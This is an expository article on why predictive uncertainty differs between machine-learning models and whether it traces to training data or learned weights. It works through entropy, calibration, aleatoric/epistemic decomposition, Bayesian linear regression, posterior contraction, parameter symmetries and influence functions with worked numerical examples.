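# Why predictive uncertainty differs between models, and whether it can be traced to training data or to learned parameters

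## What an uncertainty estimate measures and what it takes to explain a difference

Predictive uncertainty is the degree to which a machine-learning model's prediction for a given input leaves other answers possible. Given the same photograph, one image classifier may assign a 98% probability to a crow, while another assigns 55% to a crow and 45% to a magpie. Both predict a crow, but anyone who has to act on the answer would treat the two predictions very differently. Researchers try to trace such differences to the models' training data or to their learned parameters. Either approach must first specify what its uncertainty estimate measures, because several quite different quantities are called "uncertainty".

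### Distributions, entropy and calibration

A classifier's last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which yields positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers are the model's predictive distribution, written $p(y \mid x)$ for an answer $y$ and an input $x$. In a language model, the possible answers at each step are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. A model that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, can output the mean and variance of a bell curve instead.

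For a distribution over separate answers, the usual measure of spread is Shannon entropy:

$$H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log p(y)$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ answers are equally likely. Papers report it in nats, using natural logarithms, or in bits, using base-two logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a 90/10 prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats.

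Whether a model's confidence deserves trust depends on its calibration, the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right, so high entropy is not a fault in itself. The standard summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 80 right has an ECE of 0.10. Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still differ greatly in uncertainty. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one might announce a 30% chance of rain every day, while the other announces only 0% or 100% and is always right. The second is less uncertain because they have more information.

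### Weights, posteriors and ensembles

Entropy alone does not show why a prediction is spread out. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with a guess, by someone who knows no Swahili, about whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". The prediction is 50/50 in both cases. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind, such as records of past tosses, would not remove it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from not knowing which model fits, and a dictionary would remove it.

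A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights $w$, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training produces a single setting of $w$, which gives one distribution, $p(y \mid x, w)$, for each input $x$. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that such a network captures aleatoric uncertainty but no epistemic uncertainty, because its output does not show whether other weights that fit the training data equally well would give a different prediction.

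A Bayesian neural network keeps those other weights in play. (The graphical models also called Bayesian networks are a different thing.) Its designer starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any data. Bayes' rule then reweights each setting by how well it predicts the training data $D$, and the result is the posterior, $p(w \mid D)$. To predict, one averages over it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

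The more the data narrow the posterior, the less the averaged networks can disagree. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for networks of realistic size, so practitioners average over a modest number $M$ of weight settings. They may draw these from an approximate posterior, or they may train an ensemble of $M$ separate networks on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that approximations that need little compute often differ substantially from the most faithful posteriors anyone has sampled.

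### Splitting the total

Once there is a collection of weight settings to average over, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\, H[p(y \mid x, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the entropy of a single network's prediction with its weights fixed, averaged over the posterior. Subtracting it from the total predictive entropy leaves the epistemic term, which is the mutual information between the label and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the weights. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe it as the information about the weights that the true label would supply. The two descriptions are equivalent because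 mutual information is symmetric.

For an ensemble the recipe is simple arithmetic. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. Here are three ensembles of two members each, on a question with two possible answers, in nats:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
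| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

All three average to (0.5, 0.5), so they have the same total entropy. In the first ensemble, two networks make confident but opposite predictions, and more training examples would probably resolve the conflict. In the second, both networks give each class a probability of 0.5, and more examples of the same kind would not change that. Comparing only total entropies misses this difference. A difference in totals is also ambiguous, because model A may have a higher total than model B either because A learned from noisier labels or because A's data did less to determine the correct probabilities.

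The (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) pair shows a known weakness of the formula. The members favour opposite answers, yet the epistemic part is about 3% of the total. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a standing criticism: when members give diffuse but distinct predictions, mutual information stays low despite real disagreement. (One could reply that the members differ by only 20 points of probability, so perhaps it should be low.) Other objections are more formal. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance, as one would want of a measure of ignorance. That paper prefers to split the variance of each label:

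$$\mathrm{Var}[y_c \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w[p_c]$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to answer $c$. For the pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) this yields 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, so 64% of the total is epistemic, where the entropy formula made it 53%. The 60/40 pair only goes from 3% to 4%. The choice of formula therefore changes the answer to "how much of this is epistemic?" even when every prediction stays the same, and there are many formulas to choose from. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes a literature with many competing definitions of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, often motivated from quite different perspectives.

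The concepts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are less well defined than the algebra that separates them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when a model is given one feature of each object and separate cleanly when it is given a second. The overlap looks like irreducible noise until the second feature is measured. So two models with different inputs can give different estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, and both can be correct. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. It cites work finding that, in networks with more weights than the data can determine, uncertainty about the weights remains even after the data have fully determined the function the network computes. This is a good reason to measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement among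 predictions rather than by the spread of the weights. But *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses evidence that this disagreement can shrink as models grow, even where training data are scarce.

### Where the number comes from

For predicted quantities the split takes this form, with $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m^2$ the mean and variance that member $m$ outputs and $\bar\mu$ the average of the means:

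$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

Two networks that predict 18 and 22 degrees, each with an output variance of 1, have a total variance of 5. The average output variance contributes 1, and the difference between the two predictions contributes 4.

*Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to output its own variance by minimising $\log \sigma^2 + (y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, summed over the training examples. For a given squared error, this expression is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals that squared error, so the network learns to output roughly the squared error it makes on similar inputs. Because this variance is itself a learned prediction, it is an extrapolation on inputs far from the training data, and it can be small there even though no observed errors have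 corrected it.

Deduced variance needs no extra output from the model, because it is measured by running the same input through many weight settings and seeing how much the predictions vary. Training makes these predictions agree near the training data but constrains them less elsewhere, so the variance tends to grow with distance from the data, provided the settings are varied enough. When model A is more uncertain than model B, the explanation should start with what A learned about noise if the difference is in output variance, and with how tightly the data constrained A's weights if it is in deduced variance.

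Uncertainty is harder to measure in language models because their answers are strings of tokens, and many strings mean the same thing. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions of an answer. It takes little compute, but *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) observes that it rises whether a model splits probability between two acceptable phrasings or between two different answers. Token entropy can also miss uncertainty about meaning. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes models that are confident about each token but uncertain about the overall meaning.

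Semantic entropy addresses both problems. It is computed by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that mean the same, and taking the entropy over the groups. If five samples all give "Paris" in different words, semantic entropy is zero; if four give "Paris" and one gives "Lyon", it is 0.72 bits. Although this resembles ensemble disagreement, it measures the spread of answers from a single network with one setting of the weights, so it cannot show how a differently trained network would have answered. It also does not separate an ambiguous question from a gap in the model's knowledge.

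Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase a model produces when a user asks how sure it is. On average, it loosely tracks the model's output probabilities. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and compared each score with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. The correlation was 0.48 across averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, but averaged only 0.135 across individual questions. A model that states lower confidence than another on a question may therefore well have the sharper output distribution.

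### Measuring two models the same way

Uncertainty estimates from two models are comparable only if the same procedure produced both, and that procedure includes the text that precedes the answer as well as the measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took the answers of five open language models to questions from four datasets, kept the answers fixed, and measured the probability of each answer's tokens after different preceding texts. It used the geometric mean so that long answers were not penalized. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also requested a confidence estimate. The models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset in the first context, and overconfident in all 20 in the second.

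A gap that large would hide most differences between models. Rescaling the scores would not correct for it, because the change of context also altered which answers ranked as more certain than others. Identical prompts are necessary for comparing models but not quite sufficient. Kim and Kang found that context had a weaker effect on base models, which have had only pretraining, than on versions further trained to follow instructions, so the same prompt can shift two models' scores by different amounts.

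An ensemble's uncertainty estimate also depends on how its members' predictions are combined. Suppose one of two members predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.5, 0.5). Averaging the probabilities gives the first answer 0.745, for an entropy of 0.57 nats. Averaging the logits and then applying softmax gives it 0.91, for an entropy of 0.31 nats. The number of members or samples also limits the estimate. The epistemic part of an ensemble's entropy cannot exceed $\log M$ for $M$ members, and the semantic entropy of five sampled answers cannot exceed 2.32 bits, however scattered the answers are. Estimates for models A and B can therefore differ just because A's used ten samples and B's used five.

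### Why A rather than B

Suppose the measurements match and A is still more uncertain than B on some input. A full account of A's uncertainty would have to mention nearly everything in its history. Why A is more uncertain than B is a narrower question, and a good answer cites a difference between the two histories. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) reviews the philosophical case that people who want an explanation usually have such a contrast in mind. One of the forms it lists fits this question: why does object *a* have property P, while object *b* has property Q? Miller illustrates the idea with the philosopher Germund Hesslow's example of a barn that burned after someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire needed oxygen as much as it needed the cigarette, but barns that never burn contain oxygen too, so oxygen does not explain why this one did. Similarly, if A and B both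 learned from the same mislabelled photographs, those photographs do not explain why A is more uncertain than B.

Hesslow's account also supplies a test with two halves. Give B the supposed cause, and its uncertainty should rise towards A's; take the cause away from A, and its uncertainty should fall. To see what there is to give and take away, it helps to write the whole process down:

$$w = T(D, s, a, \ell), \qquad U = m(w, x)$$

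Training $T$ turns the data $D$, a random seed $s$, an architecture $a$ of a certain size and an objective $\ell$ into weights $w$. An estimator $m$ then turns the weights and the input $x$ into an uncertainty $U$. Two models can differ in any of these:

- the training data, in amount, in noise, or in how well they cover inputs like $x$;
- the seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so that two runs on identical data end in different places;
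- the size of the network;
- its architecture, meaning how the layers connect and what they can represent;
- the objective, such as predicting the next token of a text or earning reward for answers that people prefer;
- the estimator, including the prompt, the number of samples and the way one approximates the posterior.

The effects of these causes may not be additive. Suppose that replacing B's data with A's raises entropy by 0.3 nats in a small network and by 0.1 in a large one. If A is small and B is large, the share of the difference due to data depends on which size one holds fixed, so even careful measurement cannot give a single correct figure.

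The most common explanations of uncertainty concern input features. For example, *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) divides a classifier's entropy among the pixels of an image while holding the weights fixed. This shows which parts of the image make a given model uncertain, but it doesn't explain why two models differ in their uncertainty about the same image, since both receive the same pixels.

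Training data attribution rests on a counterfactual about $D$: how would the model behave if certain examples had been missing, or had counted for more or less? Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, give the ideal version. Remove a subset $S$, retrain by the same procedure, and record the change at the input of interest. When the behaviour in question is uncertainty, they score the subset by

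$$H[f(x) \mid D \setminus S] - H[f(x) \mid D]$$

where $f(x)$ is the underlying prediction without label noise. The score is the entropy that the examples in $S$ had been removing. For two models, the matching question is whether A would be as certain as B if it had learned from B's data.

Parameter attribution examines the effect of changing $w$, or the neurons, attention heads and layers that the weights define, while leaving the training history as it was. The simplest method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with a fixed or average value and measures how the prediction changes. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this family of methods component attribution and argue that it shares its basic techniques with data attribution, the main difference being what one perturbs.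 For two models, one would like to know whether A's uncertainty would fall if some layer worked as it does in B. This is hard to test because separately trained networks can store the same function with their neurons in a different order. The twelfth neuron in A need not correspond to the twelfth in B, and copying it across may break the model.

The two counterfactuals can each fully explain the same difference in uncertainty, because training data affect a prediction only through the weights. For example, if A saw fewer photographs of magpies than B and its last layer produces smaller logits for them as a result, either fact can account for all of A's extra entropy.

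## How data fixes the weights and the weights fix the uncertainty

Bayesian linear regression is the simplest model in which one can follow the route from data to weights to uncertainty without approximating anything.

### From training examples to a variance

The model describes an input $x$ by a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features, and predicts a weighted sum of them plus noise:

$$y = \phi(x)^\top w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

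If the model predicts house prices, the features might be floor area and age. The noise, with variance $\sigma^2$, represents everything that makes two houses of the same area and age sell for different prices. The prior over the weights is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and covariance $V_0$, a matrix with the variance of each weight on its diagonal. The inverse of a covariance matrix is called a precision, and a higher precision means a narrower curve.

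Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive the posterior in their chapter *Regression*. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the training labels, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(w \mid D) = -\tfrac{1}{2} w^\top V_0^{-1} w - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - \phi_i^\top w\big)^2 + \text{const}$$

This is a quadratic expression in $w$, so the posterior is again a Gaussian. The terms that contain $w$ twice give its precision, and the terms that contain it once then give its mean:

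$$V_D^{-1} = V_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top, \qquad \bar w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, V_D \sum_i \phi_i y_i$$

The outer product $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ is a matrix containing the product of every pair of features of example $i$. An example therefore adds precision only in the direction of its feature vector, and it adds less when the labels are noisy.

The prediction for a query $x_*$ is $\phi_*^\top w$. Uncertainty about the weights passes into it as the posterior covariance sandwiched between the query's features, and the noise comes on top:

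$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x_*, D] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\phi_*^\top V_D\, \phi_*}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) builds on the same regression for its probes, which are small linear models fitted to a language model's internal activations.

Now suppose there is a single feature, the prior variance and noise variance are both 1, and the query's feature is 1. Model A has four training examples with feature 1. Its precision is $1 + 4 \times 1^2 = 5$, so its epistemic variance is $1/5 = 0.2$. Model B also has four examples, but with feature 0.5. Its precision is $1 + 4 \times 0.5^2 = 2$, so its epistemic variance is $0.5$. The two training sets have the same size and noise variance, but B is more uncertain because its smaller feature gives the weight less effect on each label relative to the noise. B would need sixteen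 examples with feature 0.5 to match A's epistemic variance.

The difference in uncertainty is larger when measured on the noise-free predictions than on the labels. A Gaussian with variance $v$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e v)$, so the entropies of the noise-free predictions differ by 0.46 nats. The labels have variances of 1.2 and 1.5, so their entropies differ by only 0.11 nats.

In Hesslow's test, B's variance falls to 0.2 when B is given A's examples in place of its own, and A's variance rises to 0.5 when A is given B's. Swapping the two posterior covariances has the same effect. The data therefore explain the whole difference of 0.3, and so do the distributions over weights, which means that adding the two contributions would count the difference twice.

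With more than one feature, which model is more uncertain can depend on the query. Suppose the first model is trained on four examples with features (1, 0), and the second on two with (1, 0) and two with (0, 1). The precisions of the two weights are 5 and 1 in the first model, and 3 and 3 in the second. At the query (1, 0), the first model has the lower variance, 0.2 against 0.33. At (0, 1), the first model still has the prior variance of 1, while the second has 0.33.

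### Where the labels went

The labels $y_i$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the covariance. If A's four labels are all 1, its posterior mean is 0.8, and if they are 10, −10, 10 and −10, the mean is 0. The epistemic variance is 0.2 in both cases, although labels as scattered as the second set are very improbable when the noise variance is 1. The chapter *Regression* attributes this to a property of Gaussian distributions. Tailor and colleagues use this property by treating classification as regression, so that their entropy scores depend only on the inputs, a measure of similarity and the noise variance.

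This result is strange, since anyone who looked at those labels would become less sure of the weight. It holds only because the modeller chose $\sigma^2$ in advance. If she estimated it from the scattered labels, she would get about 100, so A's precision would be $1 + 4/100 = 1.04$ and its epistemic variance would be 0.96. The labels can therefore have a large effect through the noise estimate. In classification, they also affect the uncertainty more directly. If a logistic regression gives an example probability $p$ of belonging to one of two classes, that example adds about $p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^\top$ to the precision of the weights, and the labels help to determine $p$.

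Training data alone cannot fully explain a model's uncertainty, because the model's assumptions can move uncertainty from one kind to the other even when the inputs and labels are identical. *Regression* illustrates this with a Gaussian process, in effect a Bayesian linear regression with possibly infinitely many features. Its length-scale is roughly how far the input must move before the predicted function can change much. Rasmussen and Williams generated points with a length-scale of 1 and a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.1. When they fixed the length-scale at 0.3 and fitted the remaining settings to those points, the estimated noise level was 0.00005, compared with 0.89 for a length-scale of 3. With the short length-scale, the model fits nearly all the scatter as signal, and its error bars grow quickly away from the data. With the long one, it attributes much of the same scatter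 to noise.

The rule that only observed inputs affect the posterior variance is also specific to the standard Bayesian model. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) studies a wider family of regressions, in which the posterior comes from predicting a sequence of future observations. Its variance generally depends on both past and future inputs. The standard model is a special case in which the future inputs cancel, and the other members of the family approach it as the data grow.

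### The same number from similarities

One can compute the epistemic variance without writing down any weights. Define the similarity of two inputs, usually called a kernel, as $k(x, x') = \phi(x)^\top V_0\, \phi(x')$. Let $k_*$ be the list of similarities between the query and each training example, and $K$ the table of similarities among the training examples. A standard matrix identity then gives

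$$\phi_*^\top V_D\, \phi_* = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is what the examples take away. In model A every similarity equals 1, and the formula gives $1 - 4/5 = 0.2$. In model B the query has a similarity of 0.5 to each example, the examples have a similarity of 0.25 to one another, and the formula gives $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. The table $K$ is there to discount repetition. If one left it out, A's four identical examples would remove 4 from a variance of 1.

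The choice between the two forms is mostly a matter of convenience. The weight form inverts a matrix with one row per feature, and the similarity form inverts one with a row per example. With infinitely many features, only the similarity form is practical. The similarity form still depends on the prior over the weights as well as the data, because $V_0$ appears inside the kernel and determines which examples count as similar to the query. In the weight form, removing an example means subtracting its outer product from the precision. This is exact for linear regression, as Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023) show in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, and it is the starting point for scoring single examples.

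### When more data narrows the posterior

Every example adds a non-negative amount to the precision, so with a known $\sigma^2$ no new example can raise the epistemic variance at any query. After $n$ examples with feature 1, the variance in the one-feature model is $1/(1+n)$. This narrowing is called posterior contraction. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) measures it as the sum of the weights' prior variances minus the sum of their posterior variances. The contraction is 0.8 for model A and 0.5 for model B.

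The general version of this expectation is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For large $n$,

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\!\Big(\hat w,\ \tfrac{1}{n} J^{-1}\Big)$$

where $\hat w$ is the best-fitting weight vector and $J$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much one example reveals about the weights on average. Four times as much data halves the standard deviation, and the prior stops mattering. Bochkina (2022) reviews the conditions in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*. In its classical form, the theorem requires that the model include the true distribution, that the number of parameters stay fixed, that a single parameter value fit best, and that the information matrix be positive definite, so that the data say something about every direction. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, does without the usual smoothness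 conditions when the log-likelihood and log-prior are concave. That covers linear and logistic regression, but the likelihood of a neural network is generally not concave in its weights.

The posterior usually narrows even when the model is wrong. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), it settles around the parameter whose distribution is closest to the real one, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary between data sets. Suppose the true noise variance is 100 and the model assumes 1. After $n$ examples with feature 1, the posterior variance is about $1/n$, while the estimate's actual variance is about $100/n$. The reported standard deviation is therefore ten times too small, whether $n$ is a hundred or a million. More data would dilute a bad prior, but Jewson notes that it generally does not fix a wrong model.

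One remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, called a learning rate (the term means something different in neural-network training). A power of 0.01 would give the right width in this example. With many weights, a single power cannot in general correct the widths for all of them. Two Bayesian models can also differ in the power they use, so one can have a much wider posterior even when both have the same data and make nearly the same predictions.

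A wrong model sometimes fails to settle on the best parameter. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated data in which the correct curve was a flat line at zero. About half the points had random inputs and noisy labels, and the rest lay exactly at input 0 and label 0, with no noise. Their regression wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere and averaged over polynomials of degree up to 50. As data accumulated, the posterior moved most of its weight to ever more complex models, which predicted badly, even though the flat line was among the candidates. The same method worked well without the noise-free points, so the failure came from adding data that lay exactly on the correct curve. When they instead used one fixed model with many features, the posterior recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would need.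 Grünwald and van Ommen caution that further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar failures.

Panov and Spokoiny show in *Finite Sample Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems* (2013) that the Gaussian approximation to the posterior holds when $p^3/n$ is small, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the sample size. They also give an example in which it breaks down as $p$ approaches $n^{1/3}$. For a network with a million weights, $p^3$ is $10^{18}$, so $n$ would have to be much larger than that to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the approximation might still hold for a network that violates it by a wide margin, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

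Maddox and colleagues prove that for a linear model with $n$ examples and $k > n$ features, there are $k - n$ independent directions in which the posterior variance equals the prior variance. With four examples and ten features, there are at least six such directions. Moving the weights along them doesn't change predictions for the training inputs, but the prediction for a query that points partly along one of them still has the prior's uncertainty in that direction, as with (0, 1) above. In trained networks, Maddox and colleagues also found many directions in which moving the weights barely changed predictions on either training or test inputs.

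Weights are identifiable if different settings always give different predictions. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) calls a model singular if its weights are not identifiable or its information matrix is not positive definite. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes that neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular. For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1 w_2 x$ and the true value of $w_1 w_2$ is 1. The weights (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−4, −¼) fit equally well however much data there is, so the posterior concentrates along a curve instead of around a point.

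In this toy model the weights even become *more* uncertain. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, its posterior variance approaches about 1.43 as the data grow, while the variance of the prediction falls to zero. By Maddox and colleagues' measure, contraction is negative in a model that has learned the function perfectly. (Widening also occurs in real networks.)

Weights that the data cannot identify are also a problem for the Laplace approximation, a common shortcut that replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) describes the true posterior of a singular model as "decidedly not Gaussian", and it stays non-Gaussian even with large amounts of data. In experiments on small ReLU networks, Murfet and colleagues found that the errors from Laplace approximations were at least ten times as large as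 those from the other approximations they tried.

### One chain, and what a single model leaves out

A single trained network computes $p(y \mid x, w)$, an expression in which the training data do not appear. Once the architecture and the final weights are known, the data add nothing:

$$p(y \mid x, w, D) = p(y \mid x, w)$$

Deleting the training set after training would not change any of a model's outputs. The same is true of softmax entropy, a variance that the network outputs, and a language model's token entropy and semantic entropy, since all of these come from one setting of the weights. The data affects these measures through the weights, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is really responsible.

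The weights determine the output, but they do not show how they got their values, and one cannot in general recover the training data from them. Model A's posterior, with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2, follows from four examples with feature 1 and label 1, but also from sixteen examples with feature 0.5 and label 0.5. The weights are therefore not always the better explanation. An engineer deciding what data to collect needs the link from data to weights, while one repairing a finished model can manage with the link from weights to output.

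The simple form of the argument fails for epistemic uncertainty. If model A has four labels of 1 and model B has four labels of 0.8, both posteriors have a mean of 0.8, but their epistemic variances are still 0.2 and 0.5. The best weight is therefore the same for both models and can't be used to tell their uncertainties apart. That requires the posterior covariance or the training inputs from which to compute it, so in this case the data provide information that the final weights don't.

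Neural networks are usually in this position, since ordinary training keeps only one weight vector. Tailor and colleagues therefore construct a substitute posterior. They use the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights as the features $\phi(x)$ and apply the regression formulas above. The precision in those formulas is a sum over training inputs, so computing epistemic variance from a trained network in this way uses the training data a second time.

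The weights of all the members determine an ensemble's computed disagreement, and once those weights are known, the training data again add nothing. The causal chain from data to weights to uncertainty therefore still holds if "weights" means those of the whole ensemble. But no single member contains the disagreement. The pair of networks that predicted (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) had an epistemic part of 0.368 nats. Replacing the second network with a copy of the first reduces the epistemic part to zero, although the first network has not changed. The disagreement therefore can't be traced to a neuron or layer in the first network alone, and any explanation based on parameters has to compare the members' weights.

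### Why a raw weight explains nothing by itself

Comparing weights would be hard even if two networks kept their neurons in the same order, because rescaling a neuron's weights can also leave the function unchanged. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider one such unit with input weight $u$, bias $b$ and output weight $v$. For any positive number $c$,

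$$\frac{v}{c}\,\max\big(0,\ c\,(ux + b)\big) = v\,\max(0,\ ux + b)$$

With $c = 2$, doubling a unit's input weight and bias while halving its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. For example, with no bias and $x = 1$, a unit with input weight 3 and output weight 4 contributes 12, and so does one with input weight 6 and output weight 2. An output weight of 4 therefore can't explain why a prediction is confident, since the network is just as confident in the version where that weight is 2.

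Every ReLU unit has this freedom. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 1,201 weights and biases, but 100 of those numbers only set the scale of a unit. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that any sufficiently regular transformation of the whole weight space that preserves the function is a combination of rescaling and reordering units. Particular settings of the weights can have extra freedom. For instance, if a unit never activates, its output weight can take any value.

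*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys other components whose weights can change without changing the model's output. In the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, two matrices called the query and key weights determine how strongly each token draws on the others. If the query weights are multiplied by any invertible matrix, a matching change to the key weights cancels the effect, so only the product of the two matrices matters. At the output, adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the logits equally, and softmax cancels the shift. Entropy therefore depends only on the differences between logits.

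In practice, training does restrict the scale. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours versions of a network in which the squares of a unit's input weights and the squares of its output weights have equal sums. If one input weight and one output weight must multiply to 12, the penalty is 40 for weights of 6 and 2, 25 for 3 and 4, and lowest, at 24, when both are about 3.46. Deng and colleagues note that without weight decay, idealised training in infinitely small steps preserves the difference between the two sums, so the scale depends partly on the initial weights. Two networks with the same architecture and weight decay are therefore safer to compare weight by weight than two arbitrary ones, but a large weight may still reflect the penalty as much as the function the network computes.

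Parameter attribution can avoid the problem by using quantities that rescaling does not change. For example, ablating the example unit by setting its output to zero removes 12 from the network's output whether its weights are 3 and 4 or 6 and 2. Rescaling can, however, change the uncertainty computed from the spread of the weights. If a crude approximate posterior adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight, the variance of the unit's contribution is about $0.01 \times (3^2 + 4^2) = 0.25$ in the first version and $0.01 \times (6^2 + 2^2) = 0.40$ in the second. Two networks that give the same output for every input then have different epistemic uncertainty. An exact posterior would not have this problem, because it includes both versions, but measures based on the curvature of the training loss at a single weight vector can. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare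 curvature only between models with the same parameterization.

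## Crediting training examples with lowering uncertainty

In Bayesian linear regression, deleting a training example and recomputing the posterior shows how much the example lowered the variance at a query. Doing the same with a neural network requires retraining it for each example or group of examples. Most training data attribution methods avoid retraining by estimating the effect of a deletion from a single trained network. The best-known methods estimate the effect on a prediction or a loss, not on uncertainty.

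### Influence functions

Training minimises a total loss, which adds up a loss $L_i(w)$ for each example and usually a penalty on large weights. Suppose each example also has an importance $\beta_i$ that multiplies its loss. It equals 1 in ordinary training, and setting it to 0 removes the example. At the trained weights $w^*$ the gradient of the total loss is zero. If $\beta_i$ rises slightly, the weights must shift until the gradient is zero again, and the chain rule turns that shift into a change in any output $g$ of the network:

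$$\frac{dw^*}{d\beta_i} = -H^{-1}\nabla L_i(w^*), \qquad \frac{dg(w^*)}{d\beta_i} = -\nabla g(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i(w^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The second expression is the influence function of example $i$ on $g$.

Model A from the regression example had four training examples with feature 1 and label 1, prior and noise variances of 1, and a posterior mean of 0.8. The Hessian of its total loss is 5, and the gradient of one example's loss is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Removing that example lowers $\beta_i$ by 1, so the influence function estimates that the prediction changes by −0.2/5 = −0.04. The prediction actually falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian for all four examples, which drops to 4 when one is removed.

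Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe the loss on a test example as a natural choice of $g$, but note that the right choice depends on the setting. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) applies the idea of influence to a different quantity, the confidence a language model states.

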